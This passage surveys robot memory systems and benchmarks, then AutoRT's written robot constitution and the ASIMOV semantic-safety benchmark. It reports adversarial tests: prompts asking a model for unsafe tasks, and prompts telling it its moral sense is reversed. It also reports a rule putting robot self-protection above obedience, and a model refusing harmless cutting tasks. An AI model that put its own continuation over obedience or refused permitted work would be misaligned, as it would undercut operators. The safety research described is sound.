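In a test with a real robot, a person tapped four marked points and the robot had to repeat the order. AgentMem succeeded in 15 of 16 trials, while π0.5 failed every time, even when it received the latest eight frames. Those eight frames were enough when the task was to swap two similar blocks, where they raised π0.5 from 0 successes in 15 trials to 15, the same as AgentMem. Both systems had trained on these tasks. AgentMem's planner had learned only from the error-free histories of expert demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues haven't measured how well it recovers once one of its own records is wrong.

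### Memory inside the motor policy

*MOST* (2026) stores the past as tokens inside the motor policy. Once a second on the real robot, or every 0.8 seconds in simulation, the network compresses its camera views into one token and discards the images. During training, it must predict from each token the current subtask and the state of every relevant object, such as "in hand" or "at the destination". This trains the network to preserve information about progress and changes in the world in its tokens. The developers remove the prediction step before deployment, so people can't read what the tokens store.

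They compared MOST with the same base policy without memory and with a version that kept visual tokens but had no training on progress or object states:

| Test | No memory | Visual history | MOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated household tasks | 65.9% | 68.0% | 72.1% |
| Three simulated tasks lasting several minutes | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Packing one, two or three bananas, real robot | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

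In the banana test, most of the gain came from having any visual history. MOST succeeded only two more times than plain visual history, which could easily be chance. The simulated household tasks provide better evidence for its training method. On the several-minute tasks, MOST usually failed, but it got 42% of the way through on average, compared with 29% for plain visual history.

Another experiment tested whether the history itself was necessary. On one group of household tasks, the policy with no memory succeeded 57.9% of the time. A version trained to infer progress and object states from the present image alone did slightly worse, at 56.5%. A version with the same training and access to history succeeded 65.2% of the time, and also predicting future states raised that to 68.8%.

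*MemoryWAM* (2026) needs no progress labels. Like InternW0-Δ, it models how the scene will change as well as how to move. Each video frame takes 120 tokens. The model keeps the first two frames and the latest four in full, and reduces each remaining frame to eight tokens. After 1,000 frames it holds about 8,700 tokens instead of 120,000. It keeps the first frames in full because they show the original arrangement, which the instruction often refers to and which the robot may later cover or disturb. The developers call this "persistent memory", meaning memory that lasts through a long task.

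### What the benchmarks show

RMBench consists of nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, all of which require memory. Hu and colleagues collected success rates of 10.4% for π0.5, 62.3% for AgentMem and 83% for *MemoryWAM*. π0.5 scored zero on two of the tasks, including one that requires counting button presses. The systems differ in training and design, so the scores don't isolate the effect of memory, but a policy restricted to the present image almost certainly does badly on these tasks.

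The benchmark's own policy, Mem-0, scored 42%. Whenever it detects that a subtask has ended, it clears its short-term memory and keeps only the subtask's description and final image. Chen and colleagues identify this detection as the main bottleneck, ahead of how the policy represents the past. A system that marks a step as finished too early stores a false record.

*RoboMME* (2026) has 16 simulated tasks that involve counting, tracking hidden objects, identifying objects shown earlier and imitating demonstrations. π0.5 succeeds 17.9% of the time. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tried keeping the whole episode, which MEM's designers had ruled out as too slow. GPT-6 Astra received a front-camera image for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time, along with all its earlier answers, and directed the gripper itself.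 It succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%). People had scored 90.5%, but they chose skills, which software with perfect information then carried out, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Few of the 63 failures look like forgetting. In 23, Astra pushed a cube as demonstrated but did not open the gripper, as the benchmark required, before declaring the task complete. In another 23, the robot pressed a button at the wrong moment, often by accident. Jedlicki and colleagues did not check whether Astra had counted correctly in the button episodes, so some may involve a memory error.

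Keeping everything is slow. Each call took 18.3 seconds and an episode needed 9.5 calls on average, so the simulator was paused for nearly three minutes per episode. The episodes were also short, with at most 518 images. A 15-minute kitchen job sampled at the same rate would produce 6,000 images from the front camera alone.

In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) reduced the calls to 3.63 per episode. Astra chose subtasks, π0.5 carried them out, and a small model checked when each was finished. The success rate was 79.1%. More than a third of the shortfall from 92.1% came from one task, inserting a peg, so worse memory probably isn't the main reason for the gap. The simulator had to wait for Astra in this system too. When the team let it run during planning, π0.5 used up its allowed steps in most episodes before Astra replied.

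Hu and colleagues report that two newer Astra systems had reached about 97% on RoboMME by 9 November, one of them by using experience from earlier episodes.

### Is the goal part of the record?

| System | What it keeps | What it discards during the task | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM | Up to 54 seconds of video, summary of past steps | Older frames, details no longer needed | Separate input to both policies |
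| Text memory of Xu and colleagues | Finished steps, the next step, some failures | Details of finished steps | Separate input to the upper model only |
| AgentMem | Chosen images, commands issued, facts | Images not chosen, facts left out of a rewrite | Separate input to the planner, repeated to the motor policy |
| *MOST* | One token per 0.8 or 1 second | Images, once encoded | Separate input |
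| *MemoryWAM* | Six whole frames, eight tokens for each of the others | Most of the data in older frames | Separate input |
| Astra with the whole episode | Sampled images, its own answers | Nothing it has received | In the same conversation as the record |

In the first five systems, the software supplies the instruction again at every decision, separately from the memory. If someone erased MEM's summary halfway through cleaning a kitchen, the robot would still have its instruction and would probably carry on, though it might wash a plate twice. With only the summary, it would have a list of finished chores but no statement of their purpose.

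The text memory of Xu and colleagues is a partial exception, since it includes the next step. A robot that lost its instruction might still pick up the radio, but the record might not include the purpose, which was to turn the radio on. Astra keeps the goal and the history in one conversation, so clearing it would remove both. None of these teams tested what happens when the instruction disappears partway through a task.

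In Xu et al. and Hu et al., the robot starts each task with an empty memory. Jedlicki et al. start a new conversation for each episode. A robot therefore also needs persistent memory to use what it learned in an earlier task.

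## What does a robot remember from one task to the next?

A robot that opens cabinets to look for a banana also sees what else is in them, so it learns something about where the ketchup might be. It may also find a door that will not open.

Engineers store such knowledge mainly as spatial memory, which records where things are, and episodic memory, which records what happened and when. The term "episodic memory" comes from the psychology of human memory and is confusing here, because an episodic policy has no episodic memory.

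### Maps of objects

The usual form of spatial memory is a scene graph. Its nodes are objects and pieces of furniture, each with a position in the building, and its links are relations such as "inside" or "on top of". Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues (2026), in *MessyMem*, describe how a robot can build the nodes as it moves around:

1. A vision model outlines the objects in a camera image.
2. A depth camera gives the distance to each outlined object, which fixes its position in the room.
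3. If the graph already has an object with the same label close to that position, the software treats the two as one and averages the positions. Otherwise it adds a new node.

The graph keeps an object after it leaves the camera's view, so the robot can drive back to it later. But the matching rule fails if someone carries a cup across the room. No existing cup entry is close to the new position, so the software adds a second entry for the cup and leaves the old one where it was.

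The vision model in *MessyMem* detects only categories on a list that people wrote in advance. An open-vocabulary scene graph, such as ConceptGraphs from 2024, doesn't need such a list. It typically stores each object's appearance as a set of numbers. Another model converts a request such as "something to drink from" into numbers of the same kind, and the software returns the object with the closest match.

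### Searching a diary of captions

A scene graph is poorly suited to answering questions such as when some boxes fell over. NVIDIA's *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) answers such questions from a log of what the robot has seen. A vision-language model writes a caption for every three seconds of video. The software converts each caption to numbers that encode its meaning and stores them with the time and the robot's position.

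When someone asks a question, a language model can search the diary by meaning, by place or by time. It reads the entries that come back, then answers or searches again, up to three times. The answer can be a pair of coordinates for the robot to drive to.

Anwar and colleagues wrote 210 questions about recordings from a robot on a university campus. ReMEmbR correctly answered 61% of those about stretches longer than seven minutes. Accuracy fell to 50% when it was allowed only one search, and to 38% when there was one caption for every 12 seconds. An answer giving a location counted as correct if it was within 15 metres, which is close enough for finding a building but not a small object such as a mug.

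They also drove a robot around an office for 25 minutes and then gave it requests. When asked for somewhere with a nice view, it went to a lobby with large windows. When asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain, which the captioning model had described as a "silver machine". A better search couldn't have corrected that mistake, because the diary held the caption and not the picture. *RAVEN* (2026) skips captioning and encodes the camera frames directly, again with the robot's position and the clock time.

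### Summaries of a robot's life

Short captions are also a poor basis for answering "What did you do this morning?" because a search may return "I picked up a mug" when the useful answer is "I prepared breakfast". The H-EMV system, from *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by arranging a robot's past as a tree. The lowest level holds images, sound, joint positions and the robot's current action and goal. The levels above hold scene graphs, then events, then goals. A language model groups the goals into broader summaries until one summary covers everything.

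To answer a question, a language model starts with the summary at the top of the tree and opens only the branches that look relevant. If the text isn't enough, it can have a vision model inspect a stored image. The team tested this on 3.3 hours of recordings, made over two months, from ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Google's Gemini answered 33% of 30 questions fully correctly with the tree and 43% when it read the whole text record at once. When partly correct answers are included, the tree did better (73% against 53%), and it needed about a twentieth as much text. In 19 of the 20 answers that weren't fully correct, the model had trouble finding the right branch.

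A tree that only grows will eventually become too large to store or search. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, gave each node an expiry time. When it arrives, a language model rates the node's relevance, and the software extends the node's life accordingly:

τ_new = τ_old + α · Δt

Here τ is the expiry time, Δt is the standard lifetime for that level of the tree, and α is the relevance rating. The standard lifetime might be 15 minutes for a raw observation and a day for a goal. A raw observation from noon would expire at 12:15, but a rating of 4 would keep it until 13:15. The model can also mark a node to be kept indefinitely. If a user asks about something the robot has forgotten and tells it to always remember such things, the system writes a rule that affects later ratings.

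In simulated household histories, this feedback raised correct answers from 20% in the first round of questions to 34% in the second, which the paper reports as a 70% improvement. But on the longest histories, a plain list of past goals with nothing deleted gave correct answers 71% of the time, compared with 17% for the tree with forgetting, while using 3.6 times as much text per question. The test was hard on forgetting by design, because the first question about an event always came after its details had expired. Even so, it suggests that a robot should delete memories because it has run out of room or because people want them deleted, not to improve its recall.

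The system, called H²-EMV, also ran live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, and at most 7.2 minutes. Most forgetting happened at night. The team judged the robot's answers only informally, so this run shows that such a memory can operate for weeks on a real robot, but not how accurate it is.

### Learning from a locked cabinet

ReMEmbR and H-EMV answer questions about the past, while *MessyMem* uses its memory of the past to choose actions and also learns from what the robot does. It has three parts: the scene graph, a bank of "keyframes" (selected camera images linked to nodes in the graph), and an interaction analyzer, a vision-language model that examines each attempt to manipulate something.

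At each step, the planner receives the request, the current image, the whole graph and a few relevant keyframes, then chooses one action. The analyzer then compares images from before and after the action with a collage of frames from in between, and updates the graph.

The analyzer needs the frames between the start and end of an attempt because a missed handle and a locked door can both leave the door shut and the gripper empty. If the frames show the gripper closed on the handle and pulling, the analyzer records that the cabinet is locked. If the gripper never touched the handle, it records a failed grasp, which is worth retrying. It can also record what is inside a cabinet, whether something can be lifted and why an attempt failed.

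Banwasi and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with three cabinets. The first was locked, the second held a banana and the third held ketchup. The robot first had to find the banana, which normally meant trying the locked cabinet and then opening the second. It then returned to the first cabinet and was told to find the ketchup. To succeed, it had to go straight to the third cabinet, which it had never opened, without pulling at the locked door again.

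In another test, two cabinets contained ketchup, and the robot had to remember which bottle was easier to reach. The longest test had 25 tasks and lasted more than three hours, and nobody reset the memory between tasks. It took place in a kitchen with ten cabinets, three of them locked, and over 60 objects and fixtures.

The comparisons used the same planner, vision software and actions, and changed only the memory. Each figure is average progress over 50 trials:

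| Memory | Locked cabinet | Cluttered cabinet | 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of *MessyMem* | 99% | 84% | 80.0% |
| Without keyframes | 88% | 58% | 65.2% |
| Without the interaction analyzer | 43% | 51% | 47.9% |
| Scene graph only | 50% | 49% | 49.1% |
| RoboEXP, a graph with fixed types of relation | 70% | 53% | 51.1% |
| Eight selected images, after a system called MemER | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
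| The same images plus furniture positions | 27% | 8% | 0.7% |

Adding keyframes to a scene graph alone brought no clear improvement, but adding them with the analyzer running brought a gain of 14.8 points over the 25 tasks. One likely reason is that the analyzer also picks out the most informative frame of each action and labels it. Without those labels, the software has less information to guide its search through the images. By the end of the long run, there were typically 9,669 images to search, a search took 8.6 seconds, and the useful images were typically about an hour old.

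The very low scores for selected images are weak evidence of how well MemER itself works. Its designers built it for a table that stays in view, and Banwasi and colleagues reproduced only its way of choosing images.

The 25 tasks test memory much more than they test household work. In nine, the robot had to find something, and in another nine it had to tell similar objects apart, such as two brands of cereal. In four, it had to answer questions about things it had seen earlier. In the remaining three, it chose where an object belonged but did not carry it there. Scripts handled navigation and inspection, and nobody else was in the kitchen to move things.

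Two small tests also used a real robot. In an office with three drawer units, one of them locked, the robot looked for scissors, then for "John's cup", then for a game controller that someone had just put away. It found all three in each of five trials. Without keyframes, it reached the right cup only 60% of the time, because the name was printed on the cup and the graph recorded only that it was a cup. In the second test, the full system matched a loose sock to one in a drawer in all six trials. A person approved each movement for safety, so these trials test the robot's choices but not its ability to work unattended.

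### Does memory hold up as experience accumulates?

A robot has to decide what to store before it knows what people will ask for. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 53 tasks in simulated buildings. The robot first goes through a fixed series of events. Later it receives a request in a fresh context and must answer or act from memory, without looking around again. If it recorded only "several mugs on the counter", that note won't help when someone asks for the orange one.

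Every model tested did best with both camera frames and scene graphs. For the main model, storing frames worked better than storing written descriptions of them, and took less computation because the system did not have to run a model on every image in advance. This agrees with the keyframe results from *MessyMem*.

Unrelated experience can also make a useful memory less helpful. In *RoboMME-Interference*, Rathi (2026) gave versions of π0.5 a demonstration that they would need later, followed by a varying number of unrelated sessions. Versions that stored visual information benefited from the demonstration when no sessions came in between, but the benefit shrank steadily as the number of sessions grew. *MessyMem* avoids some of this interference by searching for a few relevant images instead of passing its whole history to the motor policy.

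Robots score much lower on benchmarks that require them to drive around and handle objects themselves. In one task from *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, by Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026), a robot in a simulated kitchen closes a drawer, carries an apple to the far end of the counter and comes back to reopen the same drawer. The six tasks last a few minutes each, so they test what a robot remembers as it moves between places within a task, not what it remembers from one task to the next. The best of five policies with memory succeeded 10.7% of the time, while π0.5 without memory succeeded 1.8% of the time. All six policies failed every trial of three tasks, including the drawer task.

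Some of those failures were clumsy grasps or badly opened doors. Others happened because a policy ignored what it had seen. For example, the best policy usually opened the bottom drawer, regardless of which drawer had been open at the start. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), which has nine similar tasks, found that memory helped mostly with recalling hidden properties of objects. Keeping track of progress and switching between interleaved tasks remained difficult.

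### When the memory is out of date

A stored location records where the robot last saw an object. If the robot remembers that the scissors are in the right-hand drawer but someone has since taken them, it drives to the drawer, opens it and finds nothing. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends storing when and how the robot learned each fact, so that the planner can judge how far to trust it.

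A robot's memory of where things are can go out of date within hours. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which residents moved things 106 to 213 times a day. Between 52 and 74 objects in each home ever moved, so a typical one moved about 2.5 times a day. If those moves came at random, the chance that a given object had not been moved after t days would be e^(−2.5t), or about 43% after eight hours. A robot can guess an object's location better than this suggests, because people tend to put things back in a few familiar places.

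Those places depend on routines, which change. In the simulation, one resident fell ill and stayed at home for ten days, so a glass that was usually in the kitchen became more likely to be by the bed. Nobody told the robot about the illness. It answered questions about where things were by looking in up to three rooms.

One method, without a language model, listed every room where the robot had seen an object, starting with the latest, and searched in that order. Over a month in ten homes, the first room was right for 82.1% of questions. Two methods in which a language model kept written notes and revised them each night got 77.0% and 76.0%. Part of the list's advantage came from updating after every room instead of overnight. A language model that could read all the past sightings got 85.2%, which was not reliably better than the list, and letting it also write notes made no measurable difference.

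The clearest contrast came when the resident fell ill a second time. These are the questions about objects that had changed rooms, on the first day of each illness, for which the robot failed to find the object at all:

| Method | First illness | Second illness |
|---|---|---|
| List of rooms | 21 of 27 | 6 of 24 |
| Written notes (one of the two methods) | 14 of 27 | 16 of 24 |

The robot with the list kept the sickbed locations from the first illness and could return to them. When Wang and Srivastava deleted those sightings, the list's first-room accuracy fell as much in the second illness as it had in the first. The written notes listed where things went during the illness, often with a time of day, but none recorded that anyone was ill. After the recovery, revisions could remove the bedroom locations as out of date. Even when the researchers added the cause to the notes, a later revision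 deleted it in seven of eight runs. Only three simulated homes went through a second illness, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A robot should therefore stop treating old facts as current, though it need not delete them. *MessyMem* does something like this, since a new observation overwrites a cabinet's contents in the graph while the old images remain. Its planner's instructions also warn that recorded contents may be out of date when a request implies a change. That warning applied in the office test, where the robot was told that a friend had just put the controller in a drawer, but people usually move things like scissors without telling the robot.

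A remembered fact is hardest to correct when it discourages the robot from checking it. *MessyMem* tells its analyzer to prefer "locked" to "failed grasp" when the frames are ambiguous, and tells its planner not to repeat a failed action on the same object. The robot might therefore never retry a cabinet that the system wrongly recorded as locked, or that somebody has since unlocked, and so never collect the evidence that would change the entry.

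### What gets stored

The systems differ more in what they keep than the word "memory" suggests:

| Information | ReMEmbR | H²-EMV on ARMAR-7 | *MessyMem* | Wang and Srivastava's sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | If a caption mentions them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Places | Where the robot was | Robot's position, relations between objects | Position of each object | Room and spot |
| Times | Yes | Yes | Yes, with images | Yes |
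| Captions or summaries | Every three seconds | At several levels | Short labels on some images | None |
| Failed attempts | No | Only through its log of actions | Yes, with a reason | No |
| Forces | No | No, only joint positions | No, judged from images | No |
| Events out of sight | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons for past actions | No | Partly, through the goal an action served | Not in the graph | No |
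| Who owns what | If a caption mentions it | If somebody mentions it | If it is visible, as on John's cup | No |
| Aims for the future | No | No, only past goals | No | No |

H²-EMV comes closest to storing aims. Its log can show that the robot grasped a cup as part of bringing it to someone, which helps explain what the robot did. But the entry describes a finished event, and nothing in the memory system turns it back into a task.

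The same is true of *MessyMem*. Its analyzer can label an image "spoiled bananas", for example. If someone later asks the robot to clear out old food, it could use that label to go straight to the right cabinet. Until then, it leaves the bananas where they are. Erasing the memory would make the robot search again, while replacing the request would change what it searches for. By the tests for locating a goal, the goal is therefore in the request.

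### What the robot records about people

When a robot keeps a record of objects, it also records the people who use them. Each sighting in Wang and Srivastava's simulation includes the names of the residents in the room. The log takes up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so it could easily be kept for years, and anyone who read it could see that one resident had stayed at home for ten days. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that records of a user's habits and preferences raise privacy questions that a map of the furniture does not.

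On ARMAR-7, the software adds to its record whenever somebody speaks or the robot recognizes a face. It builds the memory tree on a university server, so whoever runs that server may be able to read it. In ReMEmbR's office trial, the captioning and the database ran on the robot, but GPT-4o, an outside model from OpenAI, answered the questions. The video could stay on the robot, but the captions each search returned went to the model with their times and places.

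A robot can forget an event without erasing every record of it. When H²-EMV forgets an event, it keeps the time span and the first line of the summary. The part that writes new summaries can still read this placeholder, though the part that answers questions can't. An instruction to forget a conversation could therefore leave a trace of it on the server. In *MessyMem*, correcting an entry in the scene graph doesn't change the underlying images, so removing a visitor from the robot's memory would mean finding and deleting the pictures too.

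## Can robot fleets choose their own tasks under a written constitution?

A robot may remember where the old bananas are, but it leaves them there until somebody asks it to move them. One way to have it act without a request is to have a language model propose a task based on the scene. Google DeepMind ran a fleet of robots this way in four office buildings for seven months. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) write in *AutoRT* that, to their knowledge, this was the first system in which robots controlled by language models drove around real buildings and proposed their own goals.

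The project aimed to collect training data for motor policies. Recordings of robots at work are scarce, and the team wanted varied ones, recorded in places where people were walking about, with far fewer supervisors than robots. To keep the language model's task proposals acceptable, the team gave it a robot constitution, a written list of rules for choosing and vetting tasks.

### Once around the loop

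Each robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a camera on its head. A trial went like this:

1. The robot picks a spot near some objects from a map of the building and drives there.
2. A vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects in it, such as soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
3. The software draws one of three ways to act: a scripted routine that can only pick things up, an early VLA called RT-2, or a person steering the robot remotely (teleoperation).
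4. A language model reads the description, the constitution and a note on what the chosen method can do, then lists three to ten tasks.
5. A second call to a language model checks the list against the constitution and the robot's abilities. It assigns each task to one of the three methods or rejects it with a reason.
6. The software draws one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot or the person attempts it.
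7. The software scores how unusual the recording is, and the robot starts again.

The choice of destination was partly random too. The map stored each object as a list of numbers, φ_i, that encodes its appearance. The engineers wrote a list of familiar objects, such as "apple" and "sponge", and averaged the encodings of their names into φ_q. Each object on the map then received a score between 0 and 1:

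score_i = (φ_i · φ_q − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of φ_i · φ_q on the map. The chance of driving to an object was proportional to its score, so the robot was twice as likely to visit something that scored 0.8 as something that scored 0.4. The list also included "human" and "socket", although the constitution prohibited tasks involving people or electrical equipment. The list affected only where the robots drove.

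The check in step 5 relied on examples in its prompt, which showed "peel the banana" rejected because it takes two hands, a new jug for the water cooler because it is too heavy, and "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not an object.

In step 7, the software scored novelty by encoding the recording as a point and measuring its distance from the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres in earlier data. A large distance meant that the scene was unlike anything the fleet had recorded. The engineers could use the score to see how varied their data was, but the language model that proposed the next task received neither the score nor a list of what the robot had already tried. Only the map, which all the robots in a building shared, carried over from one trial to the next.

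### Seven months, mostly of picking things up

Ahn and colleagues count 53 robots, with a little over 20 running at the busiest times. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) puts the total at 52. Together the robots made about 77,000 trials of some 6,650 different instructions. One person watched three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place.

| Who acted | Trials | Share of all trials | Success rate |
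|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking routine | 73,293 | 95% | 21% |
| Person by remote control | 3,060 | 4% | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1% | 4.7% |

In 95% of the trials, choosing a task meant choosing which object to pick up. The prompt for the scripted routine asked for exactly three tasks, each made up of the word "pick" and the name of an object. More inventive proposals, such as putting a key into a lock, went to people. RT-2 could attempt a wider range of tasks than the script, but it failed so often in these unfamiliar surroundings that the team ran it less.

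The language model proposed better tasks than a simpler program did. In a test with 75 tasks in five scenes, Ahn and colleagues compared it with a method that paired a random verb with a visible object. The language model's tasks were feasible 83% of the time, compared with 52% for the random pairs, which included tasks like "open keyboard".

### What the rules required

The constitution had four groups of rules:

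- **Foundational rules** adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The robot may not injure a human being. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first rule, and it must obey people unless that conflicts with either of the others.
- **Safety rules** prohibit tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment.
- **Embodiment rules** describe the robot's limits. It has one arm and should not lift anything heavier than a book.
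- **Guidance** is a single optional line for a human command, such as "collect gardening tasks".

Asimov put obedience ahead of self-protection. Ahn and colleagues reversed the order because, for the time being, robots were more at risk from people's requests than people were from robots. They also dropped the part of Asimov's first law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction", on the grounds that their robots could do little to help. This omission matters because a duty to prevent harm would give a robot something to do when nobody has asked, whereas a ban on injuring people only rules out tasks.

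### How many bad tasks got through

Ahn and colleagues examined 259 tasks that the language model had proposed in 64 ordinary scenes. They judged 31 unacceptable, either because the tasks were unsafe or because the robot couldn't do them. The filter rejected 17 of these 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%.

All 14 bad tasks that passed the filter were meant for human operators. Their prompt asked for "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions", which left more room for bad ideas than the format "pick" plus a noun. The operators noticed the problem and refused each task.

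A second test was deliberately harder. The team set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people, then varied which of the two language-model calls received the constitution. The table shows how many of the surviving tasks were safe and feasible:

| What the proposing model received | No filter | Filter without the constitution | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
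| A request for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| The constitution | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

The rules improved both the filter and the model that proposed tasks. Without them, the filter was nearly useless, and the model mostly suggested tasks the robot shouldn't do, even though nobody had asked for such tasks.

Using the constitution both to propose and to filter tasks produced the most good tasks, 25, but left five bad ones because the filter caught only 10 of 15. When the proposing model was instead asked for unsafe tasks, the filter caught 34 of 36. The numbers are small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A model given the constitution avoids obvious violations, so the bad tasks it still proposes are harder to recognise, and a second model with the same rules is likely to miss some of them for the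 same reasons. If the filter had caught 85% of the 15, its rate when the proposing model had no rules, about two would have remained instead of five.

### Whose goals were they?

Nobody told an AutoRT robot to pick up a particular sponge. In that sense the task was its own. But the task came out of a series of choices, most of which people or random draws had made:

| Choice | What settled it |
|---|---|
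| Where to work | Boundaries set by engineers, then a weighted random draw |
| Which objects were around | The building, plus over 100 items that people scattered and swapped daily |
| Who would act | A random draw, with odds that depended on how many people were on duty |
| Which tasks were possible candidates | The language model, within the rules and the format for each method |
| Which candidate to attempt | A random draw |
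| Why do any of this | The engineers, who wanted varied data |

The last row matters most for persistence. The standard prompts did not mention data, and the filter's prompt gave the robot a different purpose, to "perform as many useful tasks a human might do around the office". The robots served the engineers' purpose for seven months, but no part of the planner had that purpose in context.

Each task lasted no longer than one attempt. The picking routine failed about four times in five, and after each attempt the robot reset and looked for a new scene. None of these tasks was a persistent goal by Cohen and Levesque's definition, because the robot dropped each one whether or not it had succeeded, and without concluding that it was impossible.

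Two of the tests for locating a goal place AutoRT's goals in the program and its text, outside the model and the robot. An AutoRT robot left without a request starts work because a program calls the language model again, much as a timer starts a vacuum cleaner, so starting work is not evidence of initiative. Editing the text also changes what the robot pursues. When Ahn and colleagues filled in the guidance line with requests about gardening or cleaning, the share of relevant proposals rose from 28% to 61%, with the same model and robot.

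The constitution was the text that persisted through every reset. It went into the prompts for every trial, but it mostly ruled tasks out. A later project produced constitutions that do more than rule tasks out.

### Writing rules from pictures

A few people writing rules will not think of every way a robot could cause harm, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules. They focused on "semantic" safety, which depends on what things are as well as where they are. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone allergic to them, and software that only prevents collisions can't detect either mistake.

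Their method starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera, such as a tidy table:

1. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, for example "add a small child next to the robot" or "add a chainsaw".
2. An image generator edits the photograph.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dining table.
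4. The same model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."
5. A language model combines thousands of these rules into a constitution, leaving out those that repeat or contradict earlier ones.

A language model can then revise the constitution through "auto-amending". It invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and looks for another. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from making a cut that saves a patient's life, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

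Some of the resulting rules read more like chores than limits. One constitution, which had 64 rules before some were merged, includes instructions to "maintain a safe and organized workspace" and to identify potential issues with the robot's tasks proactively. A longer one includes a rule to care for plants. These are maintenance goals, in the terms used earlier. If a system like AutoRT included them in the prompt that proposes tasks, they could lead a robot to water a plant that nobody had mentioned. Sermanet and colleagues did not test this because they used their constitutions only to judge instructions.

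### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

The same process supplied the questions for the ASIMOV benchmark. Some questions show an edited picture with an instruction. Others come from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. A third group presents ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. The model has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. The score is how often the model agrees with the majority of human judges, who labelled 1,140 of the questions.

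Each constitution also went through a harder version of the test, in which the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow the constitution strictly. This separates what the written rules contribute from what the model already contributes through its weights. Sermanet and colleagues tried 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. These are some of the results:

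| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
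| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% in the last row, compared with 58.6% for no constitution. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the reversed test. Under normal conditions, the best constitution added about four percentage points. That comparison is still uneven, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. Picking the best of 339 constitutions by their scores on the same questions also inflates the winning score somewhat.

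The reversed test, in which the prompt reverses the model's judgement, shows more clearly how much a rule depends on that judgement. "Do what a good person would do" works well when the model's judgement is sound but much less well when it is reversed, because the rule leaves almost everything to the model. Sermanet and colleagues contrast this with a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without any idea of what is good. Long, specific constitutions therefore did better in this test. In the terms of the earlier tests, a longer constitution moves more of the values from the weights into the text.

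The best constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, which weakens one of the main arguments for written rules, that people can read and edit them. Few owners of a household robot would check it, and including it in every prompt slows the model down. The 32 rules from science fiction scored only two points lower and are one twenty-fourth as long, so they look like the better choice.

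Amendments raised one 32-rule constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of them made Asimov's laws worse. On the hospital questions, Asimov's original laws scored 87.6%, slightly below the 89.7% scored with no constitution, while a set of six generated rules scored 94.7%. Only 163 of those questions had human labels, so the five-point gap between no constitution and the best set is about eight answers.

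A live demonstration showed how a rule can go wrong even when nobody is trying to break it. The team connected the model to a video call and asked it to judge instructions about objects on a table. It approved cutting a banana with a knife and correctly refused when a hand was on the board. Another time, it rejected cutting the banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the objection to cutting the egg as an error, since people disagree about it too.

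Those cases show why a constitution has to fit the robot's workplace. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that keep working around people. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit any generated constitution before using it, and that their own are for research only.

### From verdicts to tool calls

The ASIMOV questions consist of still pictures and text, so they don't test whether a model can run a robot safely. A model that recognises a dangerous instruction may still fail to notice a hazard that appears halfway through a task, or to realise that the robot's arm can't reach the object it has been asked to fetch.

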